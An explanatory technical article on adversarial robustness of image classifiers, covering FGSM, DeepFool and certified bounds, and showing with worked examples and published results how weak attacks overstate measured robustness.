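# Adversarial training and how weak attacks mislead the measurement of robustness

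## What adversarial robustness is and why a weak attack overstates it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, which are programs, usually neural networks, that compute a score for each possible label from an image's pixel values and output the label with the highest score. For many images that a classifier labels correctly, a change too faint for a person to notice is enough to produce a wrong label. The altered image is an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for one near a given image is an attack.

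Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by adding such images, with their correct labels, to the data from which the model learns. Checking whether it worked is harder than measuring ordinary accuracy, which only requires running the model on a few thousand test images and counting the correct answers. Robustness depends on the worst case among all the slightly altered versions of each image. There are far too many to try, and random trials hardly help. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. So researchers attack the model and count the images on which the attack fails as evidence of robustness. But an attack can also fail because it is weak, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

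### Gradients and the size of a change

Most attacks rely on gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to the input has one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the score changes as that value rises. Training also uses gradients, but it takes them with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts those, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels.

A toy classifier takes images with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, whose values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It computes f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 and outputs "cat" when f is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image (0.6, 0.8) gives f = 1, so the classifier outputs "cat". To change the output to "dog", an attacker must lower f by at least 1. The gradient of f is (3, 4), so darkening the second pixel lowers f faster than darkening the first.

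How large a change this takes depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel. The smallest change in ℓ2 that reaches the boundary is (−0.12, −0.16), directly opposite the gradient. It lowers f by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and has an ℓ2 norm of √(0.0144 + 0.0256) = 0.2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.16. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit does better to darken both pixels by 1/7 each, which reduces the ℓ∞ norm to 0.143 but increases the ℓ2 norm to 0.202.

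The two norms differ much more when an image has thousands of pixels. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. Changing every one of them by 8/255, about 3% of the range, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single number by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms, so a robustness figure is meaningful only if its norm is stated.

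In the two-pixel classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere. For linear classifiers like this one, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an exact formula for the shortest ℓ2 change, −f(x)·w/‖w‖², where w is the gradient. In a neural network the gradient varies from point to point, so the direction that looks best at the original image may not help a short distance away. A one-step attack computes the gradient once and takes one step, while a multi-step attack recomputes it after each of many small steps. Neither is certain to find the shortest change that produces a wrong label, or any change that does.

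### Two measures and the curve that connects them

The minimal perturbation of an image x is the smallest change r that alters the model's decision on it. Writing k(x) for the label that the model gives to x:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

Averaging Δ(x) over the test images gives one figure for the whole model, but that figure depends on the convention used. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first divide the norm of each perturbation by the norm of its image, so a value of 0.02 means that the perturbation's norm is 2% of the image's. Other researchers report a plain average or a median. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compare the model's output with the true label, whereas the formula above uses k(x), so an image that the model gets wrong from the start counts as a distance of zero.

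Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under every change of norm ε or less, where ε is a perturbation budget the evaluator chooses in advance. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in many more classes, they are 4/255 and 3.0. The evaluator assumes that a change within the budget leaves the true content of the image intact. The largest budget for which this holds depends on the data. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read a handwritten digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

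Both measures come from the same distances. The model withstands a budget of ε on an image exactly when the image's minimal perturbation, measured against the true label, is larger than ε. If five test images have minimal perturbations of 0 (the model already gets this one wrong), 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, 40% at ε = 0.03, 20% at ε = 0.05 and zero from 0.06 onwards. The area under the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε, equals the average minimal perturbation, here 0.026.

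Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that an attack which minimises the size of the perturbation gives robust accuracy at every threshold in a single run. An attack built for one fixed threshold gives it only there, so in the simplest procedure the evaluator must rerun the attack for each additional threshold.

Robust accuracy at a single budget can hide differences between models. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes two networks that both have a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255 although their minimal perturbations differ. Curves of robust accuracy against budget can also cross, so that one model leads at small budgets and another at large ones. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Rankings also depend on the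 norm. When they ranked the same models by the area under the curve, the model that came first in ℓ∞ came sixteenth in ℓ2.

### Why the error runs in one direction

Say an attack turns a correctly labelled cat into a "dog" with a perturbation of norm 0.05. The minimal perturbation for that image is then at most 0.05, and the altered image is the proof. The true minimum may be much smaller, because the attack may have taken a detour. If the attack finds nothing, nothing follows about the image: there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. Every distance that an attack returns is thus an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, and a measured robustness curve lies on or above the true one. Better attacks can lower it and can never raise it. (This presupposes that the evaluator checks each altered image for staying within the budget and within the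 legal range of pixel values. A bug there would push the error the other way.)

Suppose two models, M and N, both label the same 100 test images correctly. A weak attack leaves M with 60 correct and N with 50, so M appears more robust. A stronger attack with the same budget leaves M with 10 and N with 45. M's robust accuracy under the weak attack is six times its accuracy under the stronger one, and anyone relying on the weak attack would choose the wrong model.

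The ranking reverses because the weak attack missed far more vulnerable images in M than in N. If the stronger attack also succeeds wherever the weak one did, the weak attack found only 40 of the 90 vulnerable images exposed in M, but 50 of the 55 in N. M led only because of these misses. If the weak attack had missed the same number of images in both models, it would have overstated their robustness but ranked them correctly, though there is no reason to expect equal misses. Carlini and colleagues stress that each attack makes assumptions about the model, so the best attack on one model may do much worse on another, and training can itself change a model in ways that make an attack fail. They recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail on it.

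A shortcut that Scionis and colleagues propose has the same problem. They measure an attack's effort in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the model. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, they argue, the new model can be rejected at once, since further queries would only lower its curve. This is sound for comparing the models at those fixed levels of effort, but it does not establish which model is truly more robust, because the older model's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further, as happened to M.

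An attack can be weak because of how it is implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attack programs by how close their robustness curves come to the lowest curve that all the tested attacks produce together, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, one well-known multi-step attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, so a researcher using the second library would have reported the same model as more robust. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function, the quantity the attack tries to increase or decrease.

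Two simple checks can catch some broken attacks. The first is to test with a very large budget. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, so accuracy at that budget can be no better than guessing. If the measured accuracy is still high, the attack is broken. The second check compares a white-box attack, which uses the parameters and gradients of the model under test, with a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on another model and applies them to this one. The white-box attacker has more information and should succeed at least as often, so if the transfer attack does better, the white-box attack is probably malfunctioning. Passing both checks rules out some faults, but the measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack.

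### Bounds from the other side

A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the model's decision on a given image. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail one way to obtain such a bound. The method starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the perturbation budget and follows these ranges through the network layer by layer. Where a unit's response is a bent line, the method replaces it with two straight lines that enclose the bend. If the correct label's score stays above the wrong label's throughout the resulting range, no attack within the budget can succeed. A binary search then finds the largest budget that passes this check.

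The straight lines also enclose values that no real perturbation could produce, so the check can fail on a safe image. This makes the certified size a lower bound on the minimal perturbation. Exact solvers find the minimal perturbation itself but work only on very small networks. Weng and colleagues used one on toy networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and compared all three numbers. Each is an average ℓ∞ perturbation over 100 images, for turning the digit into a randomly chosen wrong one.

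| Network | Certified lower bound | Exact minimum | Upper bound from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers of 20 units | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.031 | infeasible | 0.129 |

On the two toy networks, the attack overestimated the true minimum by 4% and 19%, while the certified bound was well under half of it. Two toy networks are weak evidence that attacks usually come this close. On the larger network, the two bounds differ by a factor of four, and it is unknown where the minimum lies between them. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports gaps of a similar size. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bound from a multi-step attack, and versions of the same proof technique that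 needed more computation did not close the gap. That comparison used only ten images. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) studies networks that label every pixel of a picture and observes that the gap between certificates and attacks seems to widen as the budget grows, partly because the certificates are tight only at small budgets and partly because the attack results may be too optimistic.

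The same reasoning gives lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. The lower bound is the share of images that a certifier can prove safe, and the upper bound is the share on which the attack fails. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) describe an MNIST network with an upper bound of 48%. A computationally demanding certifier working alone proved only 22% of the images safe, partly because its computation often failed to converge. Running a less demanding certifier first, and the demanding one on the remaining images, raised the lower bound to 36%. The network was the same both times, so a low certified figure may reflect a weak proof method, just as a high attack-based figure may reflect a weak attack.

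The stronger attack's results are evidence that N is more robust than M, but they don't prove it. M has at most 10 robust images and N at most 45, and a still better attack might bring N below M. If a certifier proved 11 of N's images safe within the budget, no later attack could put M ahead.

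## The first evidence that adversarial training works, 2013 to 2015

The paper that gave adversarial examples their name also contains the first attempt to train on them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r that makes a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a neural network, so they minimised a sum instead:

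c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and the constant c sets the weight given to the size of the change. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that recomputes the gradient at every step, and repeated the search with different values of c for each image.

On a small network trained to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, an adversarial change with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel was on average enough to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network. The adversarial examples also transferred to a second network trained on entirely different images. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of the altered digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

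They then mixed adversarial examples into the training data, continually replacing some of them with new ones. The resulting network had a test error below 1.2% on unaltered digits. Networks of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the result. They did not report attacking the trained network, so the experiment is evidence about ordinary accuracy, not robustness. The training also took a lot of computation, because each adversarial example required its own optimisation and the network kept changing.

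### The argument from linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial training practical with an attack that needs only one gradient computation. They derived the attack from their argument that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

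A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from η = ε·sign(w), which raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. With n pixels and weights of average absolute size m, the score rises by εmn. The perturbation's effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though its ℓ∞ norm stays at ε.

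An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 and ε is 0.1, the perturbation shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that although deep networks are not linear, designers favour nearly linear units because these are easier to train. In their experiments, as they moved a digit further along the attack direction, the network's class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range instead of appearing in isolated pockets. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

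This explanation remains in dispute. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that linearity is not sufficient. They proposed that the decision boundary is tilted relative to the data, so that it passes close to data points in directions in which the data hardly vary. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in experiments for *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grew. That fits the linear argument, but they leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the architecture of the networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism. The attack does not depend on which explanation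 is right, because it needs only a linear approximation that is good enough over a distance of ε.

### The fast gradient sign method

Let J(θ, x, y) be the training loss of a network with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately J(θ, x, y) + g·η, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. As with the linear score, the largest increase within the budget comes from moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient:

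η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Under the approximation, it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) showed that training on FGSM examples is therefore roughly the same as ordinary training with ε‖g‖₁ added to the loss as a penalty.

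With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

For one type of model, FGSM involves no approximation. Logistic regression separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with the score f(x) = w·x + b and the loss log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). The loss rises whenever y·f(x) falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers y·f(x) the most. Because f is linear, the lowest value within the ℓ∞ budget is exactly y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁, and the FGSM perturbation reaches it. Training on the worst case then means minimising the average of

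log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

(In Goodfellow and colleagues' printed version, y also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term, which is correct only for y = +1.) The two-pixel cat classifier with weights 3 and 4 has ‖w‖₁ = 7 and gives its example image a score of 1. With ε = 0.1, the worst-case score is 1 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.3, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.55.

The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the term is inside the logarithm. The penalty on an image therefore almost disappears once the model classifies it correctly by a wide margin, whereas weight decay continues to shrink the weights. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks successfully with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%.

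They also trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s. It had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for a linear model, so no other attack with the same ℓ∞ budget could raise the 99% figure.

### Results on handwritten digits

To train deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues combined the loss on each clean image with the loss on its FGSM version:

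α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5, their first guess, and tried no other value. They recomputed the adversarial examples throughout training, so the network always trained on examples made for its current parameters. The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but running L-BFGS on every image would take far more.

Adversarial training reduced the error rate of a maxout network on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced the error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on the 10,000 images. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training because it overfitted slightly. With adversarial training, four runs reached 0.77% and a fifth 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. This was the best published result for methods that ignore the arrangement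 of the pixels, although the difference from an earlier result of 0.79% was not statistically significant.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on random noise within the same budget, to test whether any noise in the training images would have helped. When they added or subtracted 0.25 at random for each pixel, the error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2%. With noise drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25, it was 90.4%, slightly worse than with no noise. Adding or subtracting 0.25 changes every pixel by as much as FGSM does, so the difference between 86.2% and the 17.9% from adversarial training must come from the direction of the perturbation. This agrees with the linear argument, in which random changes mostly cancel out.

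The fall to 17.9% is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network with the same attack they had used to train it. They did not report results for L-BFGS or any other multi-step search. In their transfer experiment, FGSM examples computed on the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples computed on that network itself. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack, so FGSM was missing some adversarial examples within its own budget. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was therefore at most 80.4%, rather than the 82.1% implied by the white-box attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, later cited this result as a hint that such networks remain vulnerable to transfer attacks, a weakness they attributed to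 gradient masking.

### How other early researchers scored their networks

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used a simplified L-BFGS attack with a single value of c for each network, and measured how large the perturbations had to be. They first trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. Placing it in front of a convolutional classifier reduced the error on that classifier's adversarial examples from 100% to 2.6%. But when they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together as one network, the attack succeeded with an average distortion of 0.038, compared with 0.095 for the classifier alone, so adding the autoencoder had made the system easier to fool.

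They proposed a training penalty that discourages each layer's output from changing much when its input changes. They ran the attack afresh on each network trained this way, and the average distortion was 8% to 27% higher than for the ordinary versions. The gain is modest, but they measured it with a multi-step attack.

In 2015, two groups described adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

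min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, xᵢ + rᵢ, yᵢ)

The inner part is an attack that looks for the most damaging perturbation of each training image, and the outer part adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the resulting loss. Both groups approximated the inner part with a single step.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, tested their networks in two ways. They ran FGSM on each network at a range of budgets and found the adversarially trained networks more accurate than the ordinary one. They also collected 1,203 altered MNIST digits that the ordinary network got wrong. Their best network, trained with ℓ∞ perturbations, classified 80% of these correctly. The ordinary network scored 0% because the set contained only digits it had misclassified. Testing the new network on this fixed set amounts to a transfer attack, so the 80% is little evidence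 of how well it would classify examples designed for it.

*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) compared three attacks on the same networks. One was the FGSM step, another followed the gradient itself, and a third estimated which wrong label was closest and moved towards it. All three used perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 1.5. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed much larger ones, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an ℓ2 norm of 7. The table shows accuracy on MNIST. LeNet is a small convolutional network.

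| Network and training | Clean digits | FGSM step | Gradient step | Step to closest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, ordinary | 97.7% | 28.7% | 20.1% | 7.4% |
| Two-layer, FGSM training | 99.1% | 93.9% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| Two-layer, Huang and colleagues' training | 99.0% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| LeNet, dropout only | 99.2% | 76.9% | 53.2% | 48.9% |
| LeNet, FGSM training with dropout | 99.4% | 97.6% | 90.7% | 90.4% |
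| LeNet, Huang and colleagues' training with dropout | 99.3% | 98.6% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

The two-layer network with FGSM training had an error rate of 6.1% under the FGSM step and 16.4% under the strongest attack. Some of this difference comes from the choice of norm, because FGSM is the best single step for an ℓ∞ budget but not for an ℓ2 one. Adversarial training still helped under all three attacks. The LeNet rows are better evidence for this, since the ordinary two-layer network had 100 units per layer and the adversarially trained ones had 500.

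All three attacks use only the gradients at the original image, and the results of Huang and colleagues on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 give a reason to doubt these attacks. Under the strongest attack, with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, an ordinary network kept 41.0% accuracy and one with their adversarial training kept 75.0%. But an ordinary network with batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the values inside a network, kept 73.8% without training on any adversarial examples. Either batch normalisation provides almost as much robustness as adversarial training, or the one-step attacks worked badly on networks that use it. A multi-step attack could have helped settle this, but Huang and colleagues did not report one.

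In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) adapted the attack of Szegedy and colleagues to music classifiers and used it in training, but the trained systems were as sensitive to the attack as before. The choice of attack may not explain why this result differed so much from those on MNIST, since music classifiers differ from image classifiers in many ways.

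## DeepFool in 2015, one network judged by two attacks

Huang and colleagues had tested the same networks with three attacks, all of them one-step. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a multi-step attack called DeepFool, trained a network on FGSM examples, and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool as training went on. The measurements with FGSM showed a larger gain from training than those with DeepFool, and they didn't show a loss of robustness in the first round of training that appeared with DeepFool.

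### The distance to a straight boundary

For a linear classifier with the score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary between the two labels is where f = 0, so a perturbation r reaches it when w·r = −f(x). For a given ℓ2 length, the score changes most when r is parallel to w, and the change is then ‖w‖₂ per unit of length. No perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ can therefore reach the boundary, and one of exactly that length does:

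r = −f(x)·w/‖w‖₂²

In geometric terms, adding r projects the image onto the boundary at a right angle.

An FGSM step moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, so it reaches the boundary when ε = |f(x)|/‖w‖₁. For an image with n pixels, the step's ℓ2 length is ε√n.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with w = (3, 0.1) and f(x) = 3. The projection is (−0.999, −0.033), with an ℓ2 length of about 1.00. It barely changes the second pixel because that pixel hardly affects the score. The sign step changes each pixel by 3/3.1 = 0.968 and has an ℓ2 length of 1.37, so using it to measure the ℓ2 distance to the boundary would give a figure 37% too high. Under ℓ∞, the sign step gives the exact distance to the boundary, 0.968, which is slightly less than the projection's largest pixel change of 0.999.

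For any linear classifier, the sign step is √n·‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times as long as the true ℓ2 distance. This factor is 1 if all the weights have the same absolute size, and it approaches √n, or 28 for an MNIST digit, if a single pixel dominates. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, it is about 1.25 however many pixels there are.

### From straight boundaries to curved ones

In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so a single projection may miss the boundary. DeepFool computes the score and its gradient at the image and takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear. If the label has not changed, it repeats this from the new point. It returns the sum of the steps as the perturbation.

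The score f = x₁² + x₂² − 0.25 is zero on a circle of radius 0.5 around the black image (0, 0). The image (0.6, 0.8) is at distance 1 from the black image, so it is 0.5 from the circle. At the start, f = 0.75 and the gradient, (1.2, 1.6), has length 2, so the first step has length 0.75/2 = 0.375. At the new point, f = 0.141 and the gradient has length 1.25, so the second step has length 0.1125. A third step of 0.012 brings the total to 0.4998.

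Each of these steps stops just short of the circle, so the label never changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool often ended up on the boundary, so they multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. In the example, this gives a perturbation of length 0.51 and puts the image at distance 0.49 from the black one, which is inside the circle.

With more than two classes, there is a boundary to choose. Let c be the original label and f_k the score for another class k. The boundary with class k is where the two scores are equal, and its estimated distance is

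|f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₂

DeepFool works out this distance for every wrong class and steps towards the nearest boundary, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. If one class is 1 point behind and the gap closes at 0.5 points per unit of distance, its boundary is 2 units away. If another class is 3 points behind but the gap closes at 3 points per unit, its boundary is only 1 unit away. DeepFool repeats the choice at every step, so its target can change, and it accepts any wrong label at the end.

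DeepFool also has an ℓ∞ version, which divides by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference and moves along the sign of that difference. Its steps look like FGSM's, but DeepFool calculates the length of each step for the given image, while FGSM requires the user to choose ε.

With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function equals zero. It usually needed fewer than three steps to change a network's label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that it is greedy, taking the step that looks best each time, and might not find the smallest perturbation, but they believed its results were good approximations.

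### How far apart the two attacks were

The DeepFool paper measured the robustness of six networks with DeepFool, FGSM and the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues. For each attack, it reported the norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of the image, averaged over the images. FGSM has no rule for choosing its step size ε, so the paper used the smallest ε that made the network misclassify 90% of the images, and kept it the same for every image.

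| Network | DeepFool, ℓ2 | L-BFGS, ℓ2 | FGSM, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | FGSM, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 | – | – |

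(NIN, short for Network In Network, is a deeper convolutional network than LeNet.)

In ℓ2, the FGSM figures are 3.5 to 5 times DeepFool's on the small images, 13 times on CaffeNet and 25 times on GoogLeNet. The value of 1.0 for LeNet on MNIST means that the average perturbation was as large as the digit. By this measure FGSM did no better than erasing every digit, which would also give exactly 1.0. Erasing would leave the same black image each time, and the network must always give that image the same label, so about 90% of the digits would be misclassified.

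The attacks also disagree about which ImageNet network is more robust. FGSM puts GoogLeNet about a third above CaffeNet, while DeepFool puts it about 30% below. The L-BFGS results give a reason to trust DeepFool here. That attack works quite differently, yet its figures are only 4% to 30% higher than DeepFool's on the four networks where both ran. It was also far slower, at more than four seconds for a digit on the MNIST LeNet, compared with 0.11 seconds for DeepFool and 0.02 for FGSM. (DeepFool has no step that keeps pixel values within the legal range, as L-BFGS does, and this may account for some of its small lead.)

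Part of the gap between DeepFool and FGSM comes from the norm used to measure the perturbations. FGSM's step is designed for the ℓ∞ norm, which puts it at a disadvantage in the ℓ2 columns. In the ℓ∞ columns, the gap narrows to a factor of 1.9 to 3.

The 90% rule widens the gap in both norms because it sets ε high enough for the difficult images and uses the same ε for the easy ones. If the true distances were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the rule would give 1.8 times the average distance even with a perfect attack, which is nearly the whole gap for the CIFAR-10 LeNet in ℓ∞. A 100% rule would have been impractical, because on some datasets FGSM left a few images correctly classified however large ε became.

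A later benchmark, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), removes this handicap by searching for the smallest successful ε separately for each image. It doubles or halves ε, then narrows the range. It scores attacks in the same way as *Evaluating the Evaluators*, with 100% as the best possible result. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in ℓ2, the better software versions of DeepFool scored 67%, one library's version scored 48%, and the ℓ2 version of FGSM scored about 45%.

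In ℓ∞ the order was reversed, with FGSM averaging 63% and DeepFool 47% across five CIFAR-10 networks. DeepFool scored below 1% on one of the five, which had a defence that obstructs gradients. Without that network, the averages are about 66% for FGSM and 58% for DeepFool. Only one of the five was an ordinary network, so this is weak evidence about the networks of 2015. Still, DeepFool's lead in ℓ2 seems real, and much of its lead in ℓ∞ may have come from the 90% rule.

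### Training on the two kinds of example

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then used both attacks for adversarial training. They took the four trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and trained copies of each for five more epochs (passes through the training set) at half the previous learning rate. One copy trained only on DeepFool examples, another only on FGSM examples, and a third on the original images for comparison. Afterwards they measured the robustness of all the copies with DeepFool.

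The DeepFool examples raised the robustness of the MNIST networks by about 50% and that of NIN by about 40%, and a significant gain appeared after only one epoch. The FGSM examples sometimes reduced robustness, and they raised the test error on unaltered images in every case.

| Network | Error before | After DeepFool examples | After FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
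| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The DeepFool paper's proposed explanation is that the FGSM perturbations were too large. A large enough change can turn a 1 into something a person would read as a 7, but the training data still label it as a 1, so the network learns from a wrong label. Even when the digit is still recognizable, heavily perturbed images look unlike anything in the test set.

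To test this, they fine-tuned a network on DeepFool examples with the perturbations at one, two and three times their normal size. The larger the perturbations, the less robust the network became. This is good evidence that size matters, since the directions stayed the same. But FGSM perturbations also point in different directions from DeepFool's, so size may not have been their only problem. Shrinking them to DeepFool's size would have tested that, but the researchers did not report doing so.

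Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples did harm, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM training had slightly lowered the error on clean digits. The training procedures differed, however, because Goodfellow and colleagues mixed in clean images and kept recomputing the adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used no clean images and kept the same perturbed images for all five epochs, so after the first few updates the network was training on examples made for an earlier version of itself. Their result is therefore evidence against training on large, fixed perturbations alone, and leaves open whether FGSM training as Goodfellow and colleagues practised it does any harm.

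A separate problem with the gains of 40% and 50% is that DeepFool both produced the training examples and measured the result. The measurement used new examples computed for the fine-tuned network, which made it a harder test than reusing the old ones. But a network can learn to resist one attack in particular, and no second attack was used to check for this. Measuring test error involves no attack, so the lower test errors are firmer evidence that the DeepFool examples did less damage than the FGSM ones.

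### The same network under both attacks

In their last experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned NIN on FGSM examples again, this time reducing the learning rate by 90%. They measured its robustness over the extra epochs with both DeepFool and FGSM, and divided each attack's figures by its figure for the original network, so both curves began at 1. The FGSM curve exaggerated the effect of the training. Measured with DeepFool, the network was less robust after the first extra epoch than before, but the FGSM curve did not show this drop.

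If FGSM had overstated the robustness of NIN by the same factor throughout training, the division would have cancelled that factor and the two curves would have coincided. They did not, so the factor must have changed during training. A researcher who knew that FGSM overstated robustness about fivefold on the original network therefore could not have corrected the later figures by dividing by five.

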